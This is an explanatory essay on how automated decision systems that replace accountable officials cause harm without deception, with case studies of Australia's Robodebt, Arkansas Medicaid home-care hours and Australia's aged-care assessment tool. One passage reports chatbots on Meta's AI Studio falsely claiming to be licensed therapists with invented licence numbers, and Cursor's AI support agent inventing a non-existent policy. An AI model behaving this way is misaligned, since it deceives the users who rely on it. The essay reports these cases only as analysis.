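# Harm from Automated Systems That Replace Accountable Human Judgement Without Deception

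## Accountable judgement, deception and harm

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or produces the result that the decision is based on. Welfare agencies, tax offices, banks, employers and hospitals use such systems to refuse benefits, set credit limits, sort job applicants and rank patients. Some systems follow rules that people wrote out in full, while others calculate a score from past data. More recently, organisations have put questions to large language models (AI systems trained on text to produce text) and acted on the answers. The software does work that an official, a loan officer or a doctor used to do. That person had to give reasons, and others could question them and penalise them for mistakes.

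Much of the concern about harmful AI involves systems that deceive or people who misuse them. A separate question is whether a persuasive, unaccountable system can do harm that no one intends.

### What accountability consists of

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole agency, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

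The actor must explain its conduct to a particular forum and cannot be free to withhold the explanation. The forum can question both the adequacy of the information and the legitimacy of the conduct, and its judgement can be favourable. Consequences range from fines and damages to a resignation or a ruined reputation, and they include the forum's power to block or amend the decision. Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but still win redress for people.

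Transparency alone does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability. An agency that publishes its source code is not accountable until a forum examines the code and can act on what it finds. Consultation before a policy starts does not meet the definition either, because the definition covers only conduct that has already taken place.

Software can at best explain a decision by printing the rule or factors that led to it, but nobody can punish it or damage its career. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that AI systems lack the capacities that accountability presupposes, and that better engineering or regulation will not supply them. That seems right about the software, but the agency that runs it can still explain decisions, take questions and pay compensation. The difficulty starts when nobody in the agency made the particular decision or can defend it,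 a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

The official whom the software replaces often also had discretion, the authority to depart from the usual result when a case calls for it. A benefits officer can use discretion to accept a late form from a claimant who was in hospital. The officer can also use it to favour some claimants over others, so removing discretion may also remove some unfairness. Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles on technology that influences or replaces officials' discretion. They suggest that such technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values and weaken professional and relational ones.

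The worry is older than current AI. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued that some decisions call for human judgement and should not pass to computers, however capable the machines become. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described large public agencies in which the officials who once dealt with individual clients, with ample discretion, had in some areas vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. A designer's choice settles thousands of cases in advance, and the designer never meets the people concerned. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems in public agencies were eroding people's legal right to notice and a hearing before the state takes something away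 from them.

### Deciding, recommending and informing

How much a system displaces human judgement depends on what it leaves people to do. It may make the decision itself, such as stopping a payment. It may recommend that an official stop the payment. Or it may only provide information, such as a summary of the claimant's file, and leave the official to draw a conclusion.

The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a framework for classifying AI systems that covers how autonomous a system's actions are and what role humans play. The framework has four levels, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to define and measure AI agents, describes in plain words. The table adapts those descriptions.

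| Level | What the system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Human support | Offers information or a recommendation | Decides whether to act |
| Human in the loop | Proposes an action | Approves the action before it goes ahead |
| Human on the loop | Acts | Can step in and stop it |
| Human out of the loop | Acts | Has no part in the action |

A system that decides belongs in one of the two lower rows, and one that recommends belongs in one of the two upper rows. A system that informs falls under human support, where the scale does not separate it from one that recommends. The difference matters because a recommendation names an outcome that a reviewer (a person who must check or approve a system's output before it takes effect) can refuse, while a summary or factual answer enters an official's reasoning without anyone having to approve it.

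The level of human involvement depends more on how the software is used than on the software itself. In slides presenting the framework, the OECD (2022) rated credit scoring as a system with a human on the loop. With the same score, a human would be in the loop if a loan officer had to sign each refusal, and out of the loop if the bank automatically refused everyone below a threshold.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to apply the scale to recorded harm. The study collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and matched 1,901 of them to the securities filings of the companies involved. Language models coded the incidents from a written codebook, and their coding closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. Under the codebook, an organisation is in the loop only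 if a person reviews each case, and the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop.

The paper reports no share of harms at each of the four levels, so it cannot settle how much harm occurs under human review. It does report where the harm first arose:

- 1,107 incidents (58%) arose in the system's own output or behaviour, such as an error or a failure to perform.
- 472 (25%) arose where people use or meet the system. This group puts over-reliance together with deception, manipulation and exploitation by users.
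- 315 (17%) arose in wider systems such as labour markets or the supply of information.

Most of the harms in this breakdown, which leaves out seven of the 1,901 incidents, began with what the system itself produced or did. The figures do not separately count harm caused by people believing the system's output too readily, because over-reliance is in the same category as deliberate manipulation.

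*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest available breakdown by human involvement, covering 695 incidents from two of the same databases. In 453 of them (65.2%) autonomy was low, meaning that the user was involved at each contribution the system made. In the other 242 (34.8%) the system took the lead. The user in a low-autonomy incident is often the person who gets hurt, for example someone who believes a chatbot's false answer, so the 65.2% is not the share of harm that occurred under human review. Allmendinger and colleagues would code the chatbot example as human out of the loop, since nobody checked the answer before it reached the user. Wang and colleagues also caution that their counts describe what journalists and others documented, and do not show how common each kind of failure is.

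Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings. Companies named the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people share. The researchers' explanation is that a harm gets into the filings when someone can impose a cost on the company for it. They observed disclosures and not costs, so this remains an inference, though it fits Bovens's insistence on consequences. The forum here consists of investors, who are seldom the people harmed.

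### Deception and the test of removing it

Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Some authors also count systematic misleading without intent, and this disagreement matters most for language models. Both machines and organisations can deceive. An agency deceives when its staff make a statement about their system that they know is false.

Adversarial intent is the aim of harming someone by using or attacking a system. It often accompanies deception, as in a scam with a faked voice, but either can occur alone. For example, an agency that hides a known fault to avoid embarrassment deceives people without wishing them harm, while an attacker can wipe a database openly.

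Persuasive output is output whose form makes people accept it, whether or not it is correct. The form may be a fluent paragraph, a precise-looking number or an official letterhead. Nobody has to intend this effect. Correct output can be persuasive in the same way, which is part of why people find it hard to tell correct output from incorrect output. The codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues also distinguishes cases by intent. It has one category for false content that misled someone "without a person intending to deceive" and a separate group of categories for people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

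That second group, malicious use, accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched ones. The gap is weak evidence of how common malicious use is, because an incident entered the matched set only if the researchers could link it to a company that files with the US securities regulator, and the records list no responsible organisation for 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents. The larger set is the better guide, and more than half of its incidents fall outside malicious use. Some of those still involve deliberate choices, such as collecting personal data without consent, so they are not all accidents.

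Counting categories cannot show what caused the harm in a particular case, because many cases involve both deception and other faults. It helps to ask whether the same people would still have lost the same things if every machine or organisation that deliberately caused a false belief had told the truth instead, and everything else, including the software, the rules, the workload and the route of appeal, had stayed the same.

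Two incidents from the collection of Wang and colleagues differ in how much of the harm depended on the system misrepresenting itself. Chatbots on Meta's AI Studio, a service for building chatbot characters, offered therapy and claimed to be licensed clinicians, with invented licence numbers. Without that claim, users would not have believed that a qualified therapist was treating them, and most of the harm that depends on that belief would have been avoided. In the other incident, the AI support agent of the coding tool Cursor answered customers under the name "Sam" and blamed a login fault on a company policy that did not exist. Customers took this for an official statement, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. If the agent had signed itself as a machine, some customers might have doubted the message, but it would still have been wrong and would still have come through the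 company's own support channel, so the harm would largely remain.

Deception can also account for only part of a harm, because concealment often prolongs a harm that it did not start. For Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for raising debts against welfare recipients, the test is what recipients would have suffered if every official had been candid about the calculation from the start.

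### Errors that last

Every way of making decisions produces mistakes, so an error rate alone is a poor measure of harm. What matters to the person concerned is whether anyone puts the mistake right. A lasting error is a wrong decision that neither a reviewer nor an appeal corrects, and a short formula gives the expected number:

lasting errors = N × e × (1 − d) × (1 − a × s)

*N* is the number of decisions, and *e* is the share that are wrong. Reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong decisions. A share *a* of the people wronged by the remaining errors appeal, and a share *s* of those appeals succeed.

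The following example uses invented numbers to compare a process in which human reviewers check a machine's output with one in which people make the decisions and colleagues check them.

| | Machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 (e = 5%) | 8,000 (e = 8%) |
| Errors left after review | 3,000 (d = 0.4) | 4,000 (d = 0.5) |
| Wronged people who appeal | 300 (a = 0.1) | 2,000 (a = 0.5) |
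| Appeals that succeed | 240 (s = 0.8) | 1,600 (s = 0.8) |
| Lasting errors | 2,760 | 2,400 |

The machine makes 3,000 fewer mistakes than people do but leaves 360 more uncorrected. About 55% of its errors are never corrected, against 30% of human errors, so the human process does less lasting harm despite being less accurate. If review and appeals stayed the same, the machine would need an error rate of about 4.3% to match the human number of uncorrected errors.

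The gap would also close if reviewers caught 48% of the machine's errors instead of 40%, or if a quarter of wronged people appealed instead of a tenth. A better appeal body would not be enough, because so few people appeal that 2,700 errors would remain even if every appeal succeeded.

The formula has no term for anyone's intentions. Deception can raise the total, for instance when an agency misleads people about their right to appeal and so lowers a. Persuasive output can also raise it without a deceiver, if reviewers accept a confident result they should have questioned, or if a wronged person assumes the computer must be right. The parts of accountability affect the same quantities. People who receive an explanation can more easily notice an error and appeal, and a forum that can question and overturn the decision gives the appeal a chance of success. Consequences work more slowly, by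 giving the organisation a reason to reduce e.

The arithmetic is deliberately crude. It leaves out correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly overturns, and it counts an error corrected on appeal after two years as harmless. It also gives every error the same weight, so a wrongly refused parking permit adds as much to the total as a false accusation of fraud.

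## How Australia's Robodebt turned a legal test into a calculation

The Australian government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover suspected overpayments of welfare. Software compared tax records with benefit records, calculated debts and issued demands for repayment. The central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper, and the scheme used no machine learning. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney (2026) describes it as little more than full automation of an existing process, achieved by withdrawing human investigation and oversight.

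The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Two class action settlements and a corruption investigation have added to it.

### From a discrepancy to a debt

Recipients of Australian income support report their earnings each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on the amount. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker, but may specify only the financial year in which they paid it. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink service, had compared the two sets of records since 1991. A mismatch might mean that someone had hidden earnings from Centrelink, or that they had earned the money in months when they were not claiming benefits.

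Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes the process. The officer first asked the recipient for payslips. If those did not resolve the mismatch, the officer generally used legal powers to obtain fortnightly payroll records from the employer, then typed the figures into a debt calculator. Departmental guidelines allowed the officer to spread yearly income evenly over the period only after trying "every possible means" of getting the real figures. They also warned that the result could be too high or too low.

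The department tried out the new approach in 2015 and fully launched its online version, the Online Compliance Intervention, in September 2016. A mismatch now led to a debt in five steps:

1. Software matched the tax and benefit records. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later added more years.
2. A letter gave the person the employer's figure and told them to go online to confirm or correct it.
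3. If the person did not reply, could not document different earnings or simply confirmed the figure, the software spread the money evenly over the period the employer had stated.
4. For each fortnight on benefit, the software compared this average with the income the person had reported. Where the average implied a lower benefit, it recorded the difference as a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.
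5. The department sent a debt notice that did not explain the calculation. It then took the money from the person's current benefit or tax refund, or passed the debt to a private collector.

According to the Royal Commission, the main change was that the department now treated the tax office figure as sufficient grounds for a debt, without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. The job of collecting pay records also moved from officers to recipients, which reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help.

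The letters made a reply less likely. Staff left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online, because the expected savings depended on minimising contact with officials. Many letters went to former recipients at old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to average the income of most of the others. By 27 January 2017 the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it.

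Replying did not always help. Some people logged on and confirmed a correct yearly total, without any warning that the software would then spread it over fortnights in which they had earned nothing.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". Previously, compliance officers had not only checked results but also obtained evidence of when a person had earned the money. The division left out that evidence, and a reviewer who checked only the division would have found it correct.

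### Why the average gave the wrong answer

The Social Security Act based entitlement on income in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they needed it. For someone whose employer had reported a full year's work, the software instead treated each fortnight's income as one twenty-sixth of the year's pay.

A simplified example with an invented benefit rule shows the effect. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above $100 a fortnight, and the full benefit is more than $450 a fortnight. Someone earns nothing for 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit, then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Their pay for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

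| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Earnings the software assumes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | $0 | No benefit paid |
| Reduction the software calculates | $450 | No benefit paid |

The software takes $1,000, subtracts the $100 that the person can earn before their benefit is reduced, and halves the remaining $900. It therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or $5,850 in total. A 10% penalty raises the demand to $6,435. The person actually owes nothing, because they reported their earnings correctly every fortnight.

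Averaging can also hide a real debt. Under the same rule, suppose someone claims benefit all year, earns $200 in every second fortnight and reports none of it. The true overpayment is $50 in each of 13 fortnights, or $650. The average income is exactly $100 a fortnight, so the software finds no debt. The method could therefore overstate or understate a debt, but the government demanded repayment only when the method produced one.

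The average gives the right answer if a person earns the same amount in every fortnight of the period, but few recipients did. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, published the figures in a 2023 article on the blog Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over a financial year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment and student payments, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of the people with variable income had periods when their fortnightly income differed from their average by more than $200.

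The software also had ordinary faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Fixing these faults would not have prevented the false debts caused by averaging, because the designers intended the software to average income.

### 794,000 debts and one court order

Carney, citing the Royal Commission's report, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The Federal Court's count of people is lower, but its dollar figures are similar. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) wrote that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

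"Unfounded" here means that the government lacked the evidence to claim the money. When officials later recalculated some of the debts from real pay records, however, they found that some people owed as much as the department had taken from them, or more. The number of strict false positives, people with no debt at all, is therefore lower than these totals, and the settlements did not require anyone to determine it.

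Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider a decision in full, but appealing took some confidence and an understanding of a calculation that the debt notices did not explain. Some tribunal members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those cases but did not take the question to a higher level of the tribunal, and it kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients rarely learned of them. A successful appeal corrected one error but did not lower the error rate in the formula for lasting errors.

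Lawyers' warnings also had little effect for a long time. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the department could not determine entitlement by averaging, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it. In early 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, was asked for an opinion only after that case began. In September 2019 he advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings.

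Deanna Amato brought a second challenge, which produced the court order. Her year closely resembled the invented example, as she had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment for the next six. In November 2019 the government agreed to an order declaring that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed a debt. Days earlier, the minister had announced that the department would stop raising debts from averaged data alone. The government promised refunds in May 2020.

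### Harm to recipients and compensation

Robodebt caused distress as well as financial loss. The Royal Commission wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Some first heard of their debt from a debt collector, and others received the notice at Christmas. Even people who could prove they owed nothing spent time doing so and worried about it, and some people paid money they did not owe because they were unable to dispute the debt.

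When the Federal Court of Australia approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, 680 people filed objections, which *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) summarises. Many described financial hardship, anxiety and the shame of being called welfare cheats, and some described thoughts of suicide. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt she said he did not owe. Because these people chose to write to the court, their accounts cannot show how common each kind of harm was. But in 2026 Beach referred to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to a Robodebt, and the new settlement allows claims by people who became mentally ill after such a death.

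The court approved that settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides a further A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. According to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation. People from whom the government recovered money can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence. Those who want more can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia, the agency that succeeded the department, says it expects payments for individual assessments to start in mid-2028, about 12 years after a person who received a debt notice in 2016 was first told they owed money.

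### What candour would have changed

In the 2021 judgment, Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he leaned towards incompetence, a "stuff-up", rather than conspiracy as the explanation. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants had lacked, and these led to a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. The parties settled that claim, so no court has decided it.

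The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) contains the clearest findings of deception. The commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and in March 2026 it found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

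In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the legislation. In 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager in the Department of Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that it would. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead the committee itself, because colleagues may have persuaded him by then that the scheme needed no legislation.

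Serena Wilson, a senior official in the Department of Social Services, misled the Ombudsman during his early 2017 investigation. She left the 2014 legal advice out of the first response. A second response included it but wrongly suggested that the advice concerned a different proposal and that changes to the scheme had removed the problem. In his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman did not question whether averaging was lawful, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound. Neither official is likely to be prosecuted, because their admissions to the commission are not admissible in a criminal trial.

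The calculation does not depend on officials misleading anyone. In the worked example, the software produces a $5,850 debt for a person who owes nothing, and it would produce the same debt if every official had described the method openly. Openness would not have corrected any averaged debt while the software and rules stayed the same.

If Withnell had told the truth, fewer people might have received debts. The policy department would probably have insisted on legislation, and the government would then have had to ask parliament to change, retrospectively, the basis on which people had received benefits years before. The Royal Commission expected strong opposition to that, so the scheme might never have started in this form. Honest answers to the Ombudsman could at best have spared people who came later. By the end of January 2017, before either misleading response, the online system had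 already raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, roughly a fifth of the eventual total.

Even then, the truth may not have been enough. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the responsible minister in December 2016 that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. By January, newspapers had reported many examples. The Ombudsman's staff also understood the basic problem. Meers and colleagues wrote in July 2017 that the law used fortnightly income and that averaging could give a wrong figure, yet they called the debts accurate on the information available to the department. The department also received the tribunal decisions and the 2018 draft advice and did not act on them, which required no deception.

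If the letters had plainly warned about averaging, some recipients might have looked for their payslips instead of confirming the yearly total. A warning would not have helped people whose letters went to an old address or whose employers had closed. On the available evidence, deception probably made the harm much larger and longer-lasting, and the scheme may not have been approved without it. But the false debts came from averaging and from the decision to act on the average without looking for better evidence.

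### Culture or technology

Paul Henman, in *Robodebt Cultures and Useful Idiots* (2025), argues that Robodebt was a failure of political and administrative culture, not technology. Carney groups the article with work that blames a public service too eager to give ministers what they want. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, go further and call the process malign, saying that harm to welfare recipients was either its purpose or its by-product.

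Much of the history supports Henman. The government had promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package in which this measure was the largest part, and Morrison had said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials proposed a scheme that fit these aims, and some of them then kept legal doubts from the people who needed to hear them. Compliance officers had used the same calculation for years as a last resort, with far less damage. The strongest support comes from a manual version the department ran in 2015. Staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when a recipient did not respond, so they could produce the same false debts as the software.

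But the rule could not have reached so many people without automation. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, whereas the online system sent about 20,000 letters a week. At the old pace, raising 794,000 debts would have taken almost 40 years, even if every review had ended in a debt. The promised savings depended on removing the officials whose time had limited the number of cases. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* also quotes the Royal Commission as calling the software "extremely rigid". An officer who saw that a recipient had started work in January could ask the employer for payroll records, but the software could not do this unless someone rewrote its rules.

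Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024), in *Robodebt*, study the software together with its political sponsors, its users and the people it affected, so they don't have to choose between culture and automation as the cause. This fits the evidence better than Henman's rejection of one of these causes. Culture explains why officials chose an unlawful rule and defended it for so long, and it would have done harm even in a department that worked entirely on paper. Because the process was automated, the harm reached hundreds of thousands of people before any court had ruled on the method.

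## Scores that replace an official's discretion, compared with human judgement

Robodebt's software got people's fortnightly earnings wrong when payroll records could have shown the right figures, but no record shows how many hours of help someone with cerebral palsy needs each week. Agencies used to leave that decision largely to nurses and social workers, who visited the person and used their discretion. Some agencies now have an assessor fill in a questionnaire, and software uses the answers to calculate an amount of care.

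### From answers to hours of care

The assessor asks set questions and records each answer as a number, such as 0 if a person dresses without help and 4 if someone else has to dress them completely. Software multiplies the answers by weights and adds them up, or sorts the person through a series of yes-or-no branches. Either method puts the person in a category with a fixed number of hours of care or a fixed budget. Agencies use similar scoring to pick out suspected fraud, as the Dutch tax authority did with parents who claimed childcare benefits.

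The following example uses invented questions and weights.

| Activity | Answer (0 to 4) | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Eating | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting in and out of bed | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Using the toilet | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | | | 21 |

Suppose that people who score 20 points or more get 35 hours of help a week, and those who score 10 to 19 get 20 hours. A person with 20 points gets 35 hours. If the assessor had scored getting in and out of bed as 3 instead of 4, the total would be 19 and the person would lose 15 hours a week. A nurse with discretion would be unlikely to take away about two hours of help a day over such a small difference.

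Designers make a choice at every step of building a score. If the assessment has no question about nights, a person who has seizures at night gets no hours of care for them. The weights often come from data on the care that similar people received in the past, which may be less than they needed. The number of hours assigned to each category depends on the budget as well as on need.

*The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social services, describes an older case in which scores replaced officials' discretion. Officials once granted the disability pension to applicants who had actually lost 85% of their capacity for work. In the 1990s the government replaced that inquiry with points from impairment tables and a theoretical test of whether people with that class of impairment could do any job anywhere in the country. This and related changes significantly reduced the number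 of people who qualified.

An agency also has to decide whether anyone may override the score, which can determine whether the score informs an official's discretion or replaces it. According to the same chapter, caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia have the final say over tools that predict long-term unemployment, while Australian caseworkers have little scope to change the category that their tool assigns.

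### Home care in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for attendants who help disabled people in Arkansas to wash, eat and get out of bed at home. Until the end of 2015, a state nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their hours of help, up to 56 a week. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began setting the hours with a system called Resource Utilization Groups, although nurses still asked the assessment questions.

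*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) describes the new system. The software used about 60 items, such as weight loss or ventilator use, to place people in categories with fixed hours of care. For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on one of a few items meant losing dozens of hours a month. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours a week. After her 2016 assessment she got 32, although her condition had not improved.

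Recipients with severe physical disabilities challenged the system in the state courts. They alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43% and left them with too little care, according to the summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). That average covers people with a reason to sue, so it does not describe recipients in general. The state also had a serious argument that under the old system, two people with the same needs could get different hours because different nurses had visited them.

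Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, also sued in federal court after the department reduced their approved care, according to an order by the judge, D.P. Marshall. Lecher reports that Brant Fries, the University of Michigan researcher behind the algorithm, gave evidence. Kevin De Liban, the recipients' lawyer, asked Fries whether he could work out a person's category himself from their assessment, and Fries agreed to try it with Jacobs's. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the department would restore her hours.

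The software supplier had installed a version that did not account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and in most cases lowered their hours. The supplier's president told Lecher that the company had believed it was using the right version, and called the cerebral palsy fault "an error on our part".

Before 2016 a recipient could ask the nurse why she had chosen 40 hours and not 50. Afterwards the nurse could explain the answers she had entered but not the resulting hours, and nobody at the department had noticed that the calculation was wrong. The person who could trace Jacobs's result was a researcher in another state who had not assessed her, and it took a federal lawsuit to ask him about it. In Bovens's terms, the court was a forum with the power to demand an explanation that the department could not give.

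The coding errors do not appear to have involved deception. The supplier did not know about them, so even if everyone had been completely honest, the same people would still have been missing hours until somebody checked the calculation.

In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the department, and in May 2018 a state judge struck the system down. The rulings depended on whether the department had given the public proper notice before adopting the new method, and no court decided whether the categories gave people the right amount of care.

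In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the campaigners who brought the challenge say that the state began using a technically simpler algorithm in 2019, which found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal, and the campaigners say they had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. This is one side's account, but it gives reason to doubt that a simpler formula would have solved the problem, since people can understand a rule and still have no chance to contest it.

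### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

On 1 November 2025 Australia started Support at Home, which subsidises home care for older people. An assessor completes a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level, and a separate one sets their priority.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers that the department released under freedom of information law, explain how the funding algorithm works. It has three layers:

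- what the older person is able to do
- how far the person's existing help already meets their needs
- "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help.

The Aged Care Rules, which are part of the law, spell out the first two layers but not the equations behind the third.

For ongoing home support, the assessor must accept the result. The department instructs assessors not to use the override function to change a person's level, such as from 3 to 4. They may use it only to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life or restorative care, or a place in a residential home, and the department monitors how often they use it. There is no exception for First Nations people, although assessors can choose culturally appropriate tests during the assessment. An assessment with mistakes in the recorded answers can be sent back for correction within 42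 days, and the older person has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider the decision.

An assessor can therefore correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but cannot override a wrong conclusion drawn from correct answers. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before the programme began.

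The department defends the tool by saying, accurately, that it contains 11 clinically validated tests and that data from more than 22,000 assessments went into the algorithm. Neither fact shows that the funding levels are right. The 22,002 assessments came from a trial that began in April 2023 and whose main aim was to collect data for building the classification. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed those data for the department but did not review the modelling. It also excluded from its scope whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion without validating the data further.

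A formula that combines 11 tests and converts the result into money needs its own evidence, even if researchers have shown that the individual tests work, for example that a depression questionnaire measures depression. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* notes that the tests' error rates compound when assessors use them together. According to Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, officials' evidence at a Senate hearing revealed that the algorithm had never been trialled before its introduction. This is compatible with the department's figure of 22,000, which refers to a trial of the questions rather than the algorithm.

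EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* summarises the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on the tool, published on 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and published algorithms, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether experts could use this information to reproduce a result.

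Nobody knows how often the tool gets the level wrong, and the Ombudsman did not test this. The department told him that it had also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. He replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, but a collection of complaints cannot give an error rate.

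The review figures in Aged Care Guide are slightly more informative. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or cancelled 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or cancelled 59% of the decisions they ruled on. People with strong cases are probably more likely to request a review and persist with it, so the share of all decisions that reviewers would change should be lower.

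The government argues that a standard calculation divides a limited budget fairly because people with similar needs get similar funding. The service is also under pressure, with about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the national auditor, ANAO.

Critics reply that the tool ignores what experienced clinicians can see. The independent MP Monique Ryan also said that the department had "missed the point" by blaming assessors when the tool produced an inappropriate assessment, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Her objection seems right to the extent that assessors entered correct answers, because they are responsible for the information they enter but not for a result they have no power to change.

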